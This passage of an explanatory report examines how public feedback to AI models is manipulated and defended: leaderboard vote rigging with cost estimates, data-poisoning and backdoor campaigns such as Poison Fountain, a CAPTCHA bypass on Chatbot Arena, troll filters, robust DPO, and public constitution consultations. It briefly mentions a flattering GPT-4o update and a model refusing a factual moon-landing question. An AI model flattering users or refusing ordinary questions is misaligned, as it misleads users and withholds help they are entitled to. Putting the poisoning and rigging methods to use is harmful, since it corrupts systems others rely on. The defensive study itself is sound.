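Suppose a model has 5,000 wins and 5,000 losses against opponents of equal strength. Another 150 wins would raise its win-loss ratio to 1.03 and its rating by about 5 points, enough to pass any rival less than 5 points ahead. A newly listed model with 500 wins and 500 losses would need 15 extra wins for the same gain.

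Someone rigging the leaderboard also has to be shown the model they want to promote. If the leaderboard picks pairs at random from 100 models, each model appears in 2% of comparisons, so getting 150 chances to vote for it would take about 7,500 comparisons. At 20 seconds each, that is about 42 hours of work, which a group could divide. Hiding the models' names helps only if voters can't recognise the models from their writing. Some models have distinctive habits, and a company knows its own model's habits best.

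Rigged votes may distort only an online ranking, but they affect training if a developer tunes a model on the votes or uses the ranking to choose which version to develop further. Developers have a strong incentive to climb such rankings, and Wu and colleagues cite allegations that some have deliberately trained on benchmark test questions. A company that rigged votes for its own model and then trained on them would also mislead itself about what people like.

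### Collective action by users

Coordinated input can also come from real people with a shared interest. In 2023 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues analysed what they called algorithmic collective action, in which a group of users agrees on how to change their own data, and does so to influence what a company's model learns. A central question is how large the group has to be to have an effect.

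The formula for poisoned items gives a rough estimate of a group's influence. Suppose a job platform trains a model on its 100,000 users' profiles to predict which kind of work suits each person. A group of 500 freelancers, 0.5% of the users, want more editing jobs, so they all add the same rare word to their profiles and list editing as their work. If 50 other profiles include the word, the group wrote 91% of the profiles that contain it (500 / 550), and the model will probably learn to associate the word with editing.

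Changing the meaning of a common word would be much harder. If 20,000 other profiles contained it, the group's share would be about 2%. A small group can therefore add a new association more easily than it can remove an established one. If the group succeeds, it may also harm someone else, such as an accountant who uses the rare word by chance and starts receiving offers of editing work.

This kind of coordination doesn't require fake accounts, and the freelancers may really be editors. But to software, 500 accounts behaving in the same unusual way look like a fake-account attack, so a developer who automatically discards coordinated input could silence a group with a real complaint.

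### The 2026 campaigns to corrupt training data

Some people go further and try to damage models in general. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026. It asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, so that programs that collect training text for AI companies will pick it up. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. According to a source quoted by *The Register*, the project's members work for major US AI companies. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

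By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement whose supporters hope that enough corrupted material will make future chatbots too unreliable to use.

It is uncertain whether this can work. Landymore notes that few sites may adopt the method and that companies may easily remove the poisoned data. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), an article by three academics at Monash University, is more optimistic and says that only 250 poisoned documents could compromise the output of models of any size. This appears to overstate Souly and colleagues' result, which covered models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those models also produced normal text unless the trigger was present.

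To succeed, Poison Fountain must make a model write bad code in response to ordinary requests, with no trigger. Its buggy examples would be mixed with all the working code in the training data, so their share of that data should matter much more than it does for a backdoor. The campaign would probably need far more than 250 documents, although narrow damage to a rarely used programming language might take fewer.

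### Data poisoning as protest

The Monash academics compare data poisoning to the sabotage that workers have long used in fights for labour rights, such as hotel staff putting salt in sugar bowls. They argue that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies, with the state's approval, violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who held that civil disobedience can help stabilise a constitutional system even though it is illegal by definition.

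Some artists poison only their own work with tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which alter images in ways meant to stop developers from training on them successfully. In an article on this practice, the media scholar T.J. Thomson suggests treating it as an innovative response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. The argument is strongest when artists alter only their own work, because the images can only harm developers who take them.

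Sabotaging a model that other people rely on is harder to defend. The Monash academics acknowledge that users place too much trust in AI systems, so poisoning could contribute to the harms it is meant to resist. If the campaign causes a chatbot to give bad medical advice, the patient suffers before the company does. TechRadar also warns of a large risk of collateral damage. Strikes harm bystanders too, but a passenger can see that the trains have stopped, whereas someone reading a corrupted answer may not know that anything is wrong.

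In the Polish-language article *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate models, but finds it hard to count this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

Secrecy also complicates the comparison with civil disobedience. Rawls thought of civil disobedience as a public act that appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Poison Fountain announces its aims publicly, but its poisoned data has to go unnoticed, since a company that recognised the data could remove it. The players of Twitch Plays Pokémon who opposed the new voting rule blocked the game openly, and their protest worked because the programmer could see what they wanted and give it to them. Poison Fountain aims to damage the technology as a whole, so a company can't satisfy it by changing how it treats artists, workers or users.

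## Filtering, limiting and reversing audience influence

A developer can defend a system against bad input when people sign up, when software filters what they submit, when training updates the model on it, and before and after a new version reaches users. Every safeguard also blocks or delays some honest feedback, so it is worth having only if it stops enough bad input to make up for that.

### Controlling who can contribute

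The simplest check is to block automated programs. Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, used the commercial tools Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA to do this. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a program that got past both in October 2024 and sent the site 100 queries.

A developer can also limit how often each account acts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests basing the limit on ordinary users' behaviour, for example their median number of queries. The manipulator in the earlier leaderboard example needed about 7,500 comparisons. With a limit of ten a day, that would take 75 accounts ten days. This is harder than 42 hours of clicking on one account, but a company could manage it. A limit set at the median would also reject some input from nearly half of all honest users.

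Charging for accounts would make an attack more expensive still, but then only paying customers would have a say.

Fake accounts do the most damage when software treats every account as independent evidence. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that its claim is true. If five accounts repeat the claim and the software multiplies their odds, it gets 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, although the last four accounts added no new evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates this error for reports from AI agents and finds that predictions quickly get worse as one source is repeated. The simulation assumes that the reports share a source, so it can't show how often they do in practice. Honest users who have all read the same article cause the same problem, and identity checks would not prevent it.

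### Separating helpers from trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of finding bad input after people have submitted it. The task was to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages using labels from a mixture of "helpers" and "trolls".

Message-level detection judges each label separately. The software divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and predicts the labels in the remaining part. After doing this for every part, it removes the labels that disagree with the predictions. User-level detection looks at how often each person disagrees. The software can discard everything from users who disagree too often, or it can do that and also remove suspicious labels from everyone else. A softer method gives each message the score

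α × f + (1 − α) × g,

where f measures how well the label fits the prediction for that message, g is the average fit of the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and the software keeps messages that score at least 0.5. A doubtful label (f = 0.4) from a user with a good record (g = 0.9) scores 0.65 and stays. The same label from a user with a poor record (g = 0.2) scores 0.3 and goes.

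The researchers took 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had labelled and simulated trolls by changing some of the labels. Each run used only 200 training messages, about ten per user. Half the users were trolls, and a standard troll reversed 80% of the labels. "Gaslight trolls" submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them safe. The table gives the classifier's error rates on clean test data:

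| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages came closest to perfect removal. Removing whole users was less effective on its own, partly because even trolls gave some correct labels. The combined method caught 83% of the troll messages, but only 54% of the messages it removed were troll messages. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate by one percentage point.

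All the filters in the table made things worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the filters had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with. The same weakness would help someone who plants a claim that nobody else has rated. Removing suspicious users discarded only troll messages in this case, yet it produced the highest error rate, and the researchers don't explain why.

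They also tested the methods on 527 messages from 81 public conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the public's messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. The soft score identified troll messages more accurately than message-level detection did. They tested only detection here and did not train a chatbot on the filtered conversations.

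### Why most of the people removed may be innocent

Trolls made up half the users in that benchmark, but they may be much rarer in a large product. Suppose 2% of 10,000 users are trolls, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | Trolls | Helpers |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 200 | 9,800 |
| Flagged | 180 | 490 |
| Kept | 20 | 9,310 |

Of the 670 people flagged and removed, 490 (73%) are helpers. If half the users were trolls, the same detector would flag 4,500 trolls and 250 helpers, so only 5% of those removed would be helpers. A detector's accuracy on a benchmark with many trolls is therefore a poor guide to what share of the people it removes elsewhere will be helpers.

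The filter may still be useful. It cuts the trolls' share of the remaining users from 2% to 0.2% and removes only 5% of the helpers, which would hardly hurt training if those helpers were a random sample. What the developer does with flagged users also matters. Leaving the 490 innocent people's ratings out of training does them little direct harm, but closing their accounts would be serious.

For only 10% of the flagged people to be innocent, the detector would have to flag no more than about 20 helpers, or 0.2% of all helpers. The developer could instead run a second check on the 670 flagged people. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 162 trolls and about 25 helpers, so 13% of those removed would be innocent. In practice, whatever caused the first detector to flag a helper may also cause the second to do so.

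### Sincere people with unusual views

False alarms are unlikely to fall evenly on all users. Suppose 600 of the 9,800 helpers write in a dialect that the detector handles badly. If it wrongly flags 360 of them and 130 of the other helpers, the overall false alarm rate is still 5%, but the system loses 60% of the dialect speakers and only 1.4% of everyone else.

People with unusual opinions face a similar risk, because many detectors treat disagreement as a sign of bad faith. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes flagging voters whose preferences differ from the usual pattern, on the assumption that honest voters like similar models. According to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Chatbot Arena already compares each user's ratings with past ratings. In the college example, low-income students seeking information about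 the Pell Grant would disagree with 80% of users. Such a filter could remove them before any voting rule considered their needs.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out people who contradict themselves can change the result. In a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so a filter meant to remove noise would also have made the standard of harm stricter.

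Ordinary raters are often inconsistent. In a second dataset, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar items they rated. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so this filter may not single out any particular group. They leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model.

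A developer can check whether people are paying attention without judging their opinions. When Ju and colleagues hired crowdworkers to label the BlenderBot conversations, they included one conversation with a known answer and discarded the work of people who got it wrong. This check works only for questions with a clear answer, and a careful manipulator would pass it.

Another approach is to screen people's choices between replies. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks a reward model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They identified 32 features related to safety and scored each pair of replies by whether the preferred one showed more signs of safe behaviour. Discarding a small number of the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward model's results on a safety test. But this method first removes the cases where people preferred the less cautious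 reply, even when they had good reason to. An attacker could also use the scores, since reversing the choices in a few of the highest-scoring pairs made the reward model much less safe and hardly affected its results on ordinary chat.

### Caps and robust averages

A developer who can't tell who the manipulators are can limit everyone's influence. In the earlier example, a manipulator's 200 ratings made up 67% of those on a false claim. Suppose they all came from one account, and no honest user gave more than five ratings on the subject. If the developer counted at most five ratings per account on any subject, the manipulator's share would fall to about 5%. The manipulator could bring it back to 67% by spreading the 200 ratings across 40 accounts. The cap would also discard 195 ratings from an expert who had carefully rated 200 replies on one subject.

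Robust averages limit the effect of extreme ratings. A trimmed mean, for example, discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest. Suppose 90 people's ratings of a reply are spread evenly between 5 and 7, and ten manipulators rate it 0. The ordinary average is 5.4. Dropping the ten lowest and ten highest ratings raises it to about 5.9, close to the average of 6 without the manipulators. If 20 of the 100 raters were manipulators, ten zeros would remain after trimming and the trimmed mean would be about 5.1. Trimming can also discard the most important ratings, as it would if the ten zeros came from people the reply had insulted.

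Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) apply trimming to DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their attacker reverses some of the recorded pairwise choices, so that the losing reply appears to have won. They represent each reply as a fixed list of numbers and study a simplified model that gives each number a weight. If v is the difference between the two replies' lists, reversing the choice changes that pair's effect on a training step by β × v, whatever the model has already learned.

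The size of this change, s = β‖v‖, is the pair's impact. The developer can calculate it before training, and reversing the choice doesn't affect it. The method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest impact without trying to work out which choices are false. K is the greatest number of reversals the developer expects.

Some reversed pairs may remain, but together they can change the average training step by at most

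K × δ / (N − K),

where N is the original number of pairs and δ is the largest impact among those kept. With 1,000 pairs, K = 50 and δ = 0.8, the limit is about 0.042. The full guarantee also has to allow for the honest pairs that trimming throws away. Yang and colleagues give a limit on this second error that a developer can calculate from the impacts alone. It includes the total impact of the removed pairs divided by N, which is already the most that K reversals could do to ordinary DPO. The guarantee calculated this way is therefore never tighter than the limit for no defence at all. Trimming helps if the actual loss from discarding good pairs is much smaller than its limit, which has to be measured.

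The researchers measured it on 160,000 pairs from a dataset based on Reddit, with 30% of the choices reversed. They compared each tuned model with one trained on the original data, using KL divergence (0 means identical):

| Choices reversed | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 with the largest impact | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| 48,000 at random | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| None, with K still set to 48,000 | 0 | 0.018 |

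The first attack reverses exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes, so the remaining 0.018 is the effect of losing them. The gain against random reversals is smaller than the variation between runs. In a more sophisticated attack, the reversals were selected to push the model towards a particular policy. Trimming alone left the model's weights slightly further from the clean model's than ordinary DPO did. Adding trimming to an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model made the KL divergence 9% lower than it was with the penalty alone.

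A softer version gives high-impact pairs less weight instead of removing them. Its divergence was 0.064 under the first attack and 0.007 on clean data, so it protects less but also does less harm when there is no attack. Yang and colleagues call a 30% reversal rate a severe stress test, and found that with fewer reversals their defences could do more harm than good. They used existing datasets and did not test live ratings from users.

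### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Trim-K assumes that the attacker finishes before training starts. When a product keeps learning, an attacker can watch how it responds and change tactics. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on the damage such an attacker could do.

In this setting, the model learns from one item at a time. Each item has a fixed probability ε of coming from an attacker, who can see the model's weights and its whole training history. The attacker may submit anything within a set range.

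A running average of ratings shows how this works. After each rating z, the software updates its estimate θ to

(1 − η) × θ + η × z,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose honest users always give 6 out of 10, the attacker supplies 2% of the ratings, and no rating can be below 0. However cleverly the attacker times the low ratings, the long-run average can't fall below 5.88 (0.98 × 6). The learning rate determines how much a run of bad luck matters. If three hostile ratings arrive in a row, the estimate falls from 6 to 0.75 with η = 0.5, but only to 5.82 with η = 0.01. The slower learner also takes longer to follow a real change in people's opinions.

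For more complicated learners, the researchers choose a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. They then find a value c such that, for every state and every permitted attack,

damage now + average λ after the update − λ before the update ≤ c.

Adding these inequalities over many updates cancels every λ term except the first and last, so the long-run average damage can't exceed c. Damage can exceed c for a while only if λ is falling, and λ can't fall forever. This bound holds for every strategy within the rules, including unforeseen ones.

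Bose and colleagues tried this on reward learning with HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot replies scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The language model BERT converted each message and reply into numbers, which the team reduced to 30 main components, and the reward was a weighted sum of these. Each update also shrank the existing weights slightly, so the effect of any one item faded over time. The team searched for a learning rate and a rate of shrinkage that balanced accuracy on honest data against the certified limit on damage. Well-chosen settings lowered that limit, while poor ones left the reward model vulnerable. In separate tests on image classification, with 1–5% of the data poisoned, every attack the team tried did less damage than the certified limit.

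The guarantee assumes that ε, the hostile share of ratings, stays fixed. If a campaign raises that share from 2% to 20% for a weekend, the limit calculated for 2% no longer applies. Even when the limit applies, it covers only the long-run average, so the model could still perform badly for a week. The calculations cover averages and simple linear models, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks, such as those behind chatbots, to future work. Stronger shrinkage and slower learning also weaken the effect of honest feedback.

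### Giving user signals a smaller role

A developer can also use audience input without making it the objective. In Human Guided Exploration, for example, the crowd's comparisons affected where a robot searched but not what counted as success. A chatbot rarely has a goal that software can check, but its developer can still keep users' reactions out of the main reward.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that trained models to predict whether users of its public chatbot would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions correlated well with the team's main reward model, but several biases made them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often left clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, where thanks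 and goodbyes are common, which encouraged flattery. The share of positive ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the activity instead of the reply.

After an experiment with one version failed, the team used these predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies. In an invented example, the reward model scores three replies 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, and the thumbs model scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. If the thumbs score has a weight of 0.2, the totals are 2.02, 2.08 and 0.70. The users' signal decides between the two good replies but can't make the bad one win, because it can never make up a gap of more than 0.2. It also can't make a good reply win if the reward model wrongly scores it more than 0.2 below another. If the winning replies become training examples, these small effects can add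 up over many rounds.

### Testing for planted behaviour

Before release, the developer can test a new version on questions kept out of training. Hillel and colleagues found that general tests can miss a planted claim. A better test would focus on subjects that have recently received unusual ratings. It should use both multiple-choice and open questions, because a claim may appear in only one kind of answer.

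Asking more questions makes a test more likely to catch a planted claim. If the claim appears in 1% of answers on a subject, a test with 100 answers on that subject has a 63% chance of catching it at least once, and one with 300 answers has a 95% chance. But the developer has to ask about the right subject. Testing helps much less against a backdoor, because the developer is unlikely to guess the trigger.

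The developer can also train a second version without the suspect feedback, such as ratings from accounts opened in the past week, and compare the two. This could reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but it requires another training run. Some differences will be improvements that new users sincerely wanted, so someone still has to decide which changes to accept. With either test, feedback is lost only if the developer rejects the update.

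### Staged release

In a staged release, a small share of users get the new version first. If a product has 500 million weekly users, starting with 1% limits a bad update to 5 million people. The developer can also compare these users' experience with everyone else's.

Common problems show up quickly in such a comparison. The developer needs about 8,000 ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of thumbs-down ratings from 5% to 6%. Rare problems are harder to find, since a planted behaviour that affects one conversation in 10,000 will appear about ten times in 100,000 conversations, and perhaps none of those users will complain. If the developer measures only approval, a staged release also misses harm that people enjoy, as OpenAI's small-scale tests of the flattering GPT-4o update did.

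Testing each new version before full release slows training for products that learn quickly. A one-day trial of each version of Cursor's Tab model would take as long as 12 to 16 of its usual training steps. The company would also collect less data on the new version, because most users would still be reacting to the old one.

### Rolling back an update

If a developer releases a bad version, it can restore an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This requires a saved copy of the old weights and is much faster than retraining, but it also removes everything the model has learned since that copy was saved. If a developer updates a model every five hours and notices a problem after two days, rolling back discards nine or ten updates, most of which may have been improvements.

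Rollback works only if the saved version is clean. A backdoor can go unnoticed for months, and by then every recent saved version may contain it. The developer therefore needs to keep some older versions and a record of the input each was trained on.

Restoring the weights leaves the bad ratings in the training data. Unless the developer finds and removes them, the next update may teach the model the same behaviour again. A developer with good records can discard the suspect ratings and retrain the last clean version on the rest. This recovers most of the lost improvements but takes more computing time. To find the suspect ratings, the developer has to run a troll detector on the stored data, which carries the same risk of removing innocent people's input.

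## Asking the public to write the rules

A developer can ask people how a chatbot should behave in general, rather than have them judge single replies, and train it to follow their answers. Companies often keep such rules in a document. Anthropic calls its list of principles for the chatbot Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Each company has consulted about a thousand people on what these rules should be, and Meta has held public forums on its AI products.

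A consultation is binding if the developer has to adopt the outcome, and advisory if the developer can change or ignore it. All of these consultations were advisory, but the companies used the results in different ways.

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a chatbot to follow written principles. A language model drafts a reply, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the chatbot on the rewritten replies. A model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, much as human choices would. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

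### Collecting principles from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the US public write a constitution. The two organisations recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company, aiming to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because the company's tools did not track race.

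The team also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without this screen had produced poor data. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and the team assumed the screen would not bias the sample too much. But if awareness was still near that level, the screen could have excluded about two in five adults. Those people may still have to deal with a chatbot when they contact a bank or government office.

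Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements.

The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, because people in pilots without examples were confused and made out-of-scope proposals. Seven drew on Anthropic's constitution. Others represented a range of views, such as that the AI should put marginalised communities first or that it should never censor offensive content. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference to the result because participants' statements soon outnumbered them, but the examples may still have influenced the kinds of rule people thought to propose.

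### From votes to a constitution

The team removed about three-quarters of the statements it received, leaving 275. It cut those that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, though it rewrote some to keep them. Much of this was routine, but the moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. A company can decide whether to give a chatbot that ability, however, and the public might have had a view on it.

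To choose among the rest, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The score multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

Group A had 708 people and group B had 386. (These add up to more than 1,002, and the paper doesn't explain why.) Suppose all of group A but only 70% of group B agree with a statement. Its overall support is 89%, but its score is 0.70. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores higher, at 0.74, although it is less popular overall.

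*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score gives a group that votes differently from the rest some power to block a statement, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group rejects a rule because it would make the chatbot harder for blind people to use, and everyone else agrees with the rule, it still scores 0.81.

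The team counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until it had the same number. Matching the two documents made training more likely to succeed and the comparison cleaner. It also meant the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas to include.

The resulting cut-off was 0.723, close to the median score of 0.70, so chance probably decided whether some statements met it. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each got about 139 votes, including 49 from the smaller group. A statement that 85% of each group would support could then score from about 0.62 to 0.83, depending on who voted on it.

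Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turned a requirement into a comparison, so if both replies are rude, the model picks the less rude one. The team gave every principle equal weight, although people probably cared about some more than others. It left the model to resolve any conflicts between them.

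Huang and colleagues found that people were not sharply divided on most statements, and suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides. People may have agreed partly because the statements were so general, since few would vote against a principle like respect. The researchers acknowledge that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

### Comparing the public's rules with the company's

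The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human ratings used to train the models to be helpful. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

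| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, judged by paid raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, judged by paid raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, as chatbot leaderboards do. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the last row as harmlessness in their text, which would favour Anthropic's constitution, but they label it "harmfulness" in their table. The difference is small either way.

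The clearest difference was on a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's rules was less biased on all nine social dimensions, and disability showed a comparatively large improvement. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result. They trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary across training runs.

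The model trained on the American public's rules matched the opinions of every American political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the rules on impartiality. Many people may want a chatbot to stay out of political arguments that they would join themselves.

The same rules seem to have made the model more willing to answer factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

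None of these tests directly measured whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows a particular principle in its constitution. Huang and colleagues did present one of the public's principles to the model trained on them, and its response agreed with the principle. This is weak evidence that the model follows the principle, since a model can endorse a rule and still break it.

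Anthropic had no obligation to use the public constitution in its products. It added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, according to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3. The public therefore seems to have influenced a deployed model, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples, then worked out rules from their answers. Around a third of them lived in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

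The participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 messages that a user might send to a chatbot, on subjects where people's values differ. For each message, they ranked four replies and gave their reasons. OpenAI selected the messages and generated the replies, three of which represented different opinions about the best answer.

To find out where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the document. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI doesn't define agreement precisely, but if it means putting two replies in the same order, random rankings would agree 50% of the time.

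The figure also depends on how one model interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Where the Model Spec is vague, the model may have favoured replies that people tend to like, so the 80% could overstate how much the public agrees with what OpenAI wrote.

The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model suggested new wording, and software kept the suggestions that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. Only the researcher noticed that participants would value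 attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger group.

OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to do with the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two summaries of the announcement, describe three of the decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
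|---|---|---|
| Clarify that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It made an existing rule clearer |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted OpenAI's existing intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

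Many participants supported the last two proposals. In these three cases, public support led OpenAI to clarify a rule but not to relax one immediately. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority in the Model Spec.

OpenAI points out that participants judged each reply on its own and didn't have to consider wider effects. Someone could like a tailored political message in one conversation and still object to a campaign sending out millions of them. This is a good reason not to treat the rankings as a vote on policy. OpenAI therefore never asked participants about the risk that decided the matter. It also didn't show them the final proposals to check that it had understood what they meant.

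In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity "in control of how AI is used and how AI behaviors are shaped", but its staff still make the final decisions. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that public feedback from forms, published criticism and consultations has led to many changes since the first version, but it doesn't give a number.

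Changing the Model Spec doesn't immediately change the chatbot. OpenAI usually writes it to describe how it wants the chatbot to behave within about three months, and training can lag behind or fail to teach a rule properly.

### The 2026 follow-up

In January 2026, OpenAI published more data from the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants rated criteria for a good reply, such as whether it should cite evidence, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add their own criteria. After removing unusable entries, the team had about 15,000 criteria for 986 messages.

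The researchers used these criteria to score replies. A criterion that a reply meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

The second factor gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but it grows slowly. A criterion with an average rating of 4 from 16 people contributes 8 points (4 × 2), the same as one that a single person rated 8. The slow growth matters because only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. As with the voting rules, a different formula could favour different replies.

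A shorter version of the data keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each message and leaves out those that conflict with them. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion with a positive average rating was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version kept neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

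They tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the messages, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. This makes sense because individuals disagree, and no single score can match all of them.

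OpenAI did not treat these criteria as rules. Hitzig and colleagues say the criteria represent the participants' views, not the company's, and that a higher score is not always better. They used the scores to compare existing GPT-5 models and do not report changing any model to raise its score.

### Meta's community forums

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers a Meta forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what principles should guide chatbots. The forum used deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, learns about a subject and discusses it in small groups, and then answers the survey again.

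The second survey can show what people think once they have heard arguments, which Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's consultation could not. Huang and colleagues say they would like to add discussion between participants. But discussion gives organisers another way to influence the outcome, because they decide what information people receive.

Another forum in October 2024 involved 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They discussed how AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, should interact with people and how far they should offer personalised help without being asked. These countries were largely missing from the earlier exercises, although OpenAI's consultation included India.

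Meta says it uses the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", which makes the forums advisory. Stanford publishes the results, so outsiders can compare them with what Meta later does. Even when the two match, outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta followed the public's advice or had already planned the same thing. Some findings are also too general to show a product team what to change. According to Social Media Today, for example, majorities in all four countries in the earlier forum thought that AI had had a positive impact.

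### What a sample of the public adds

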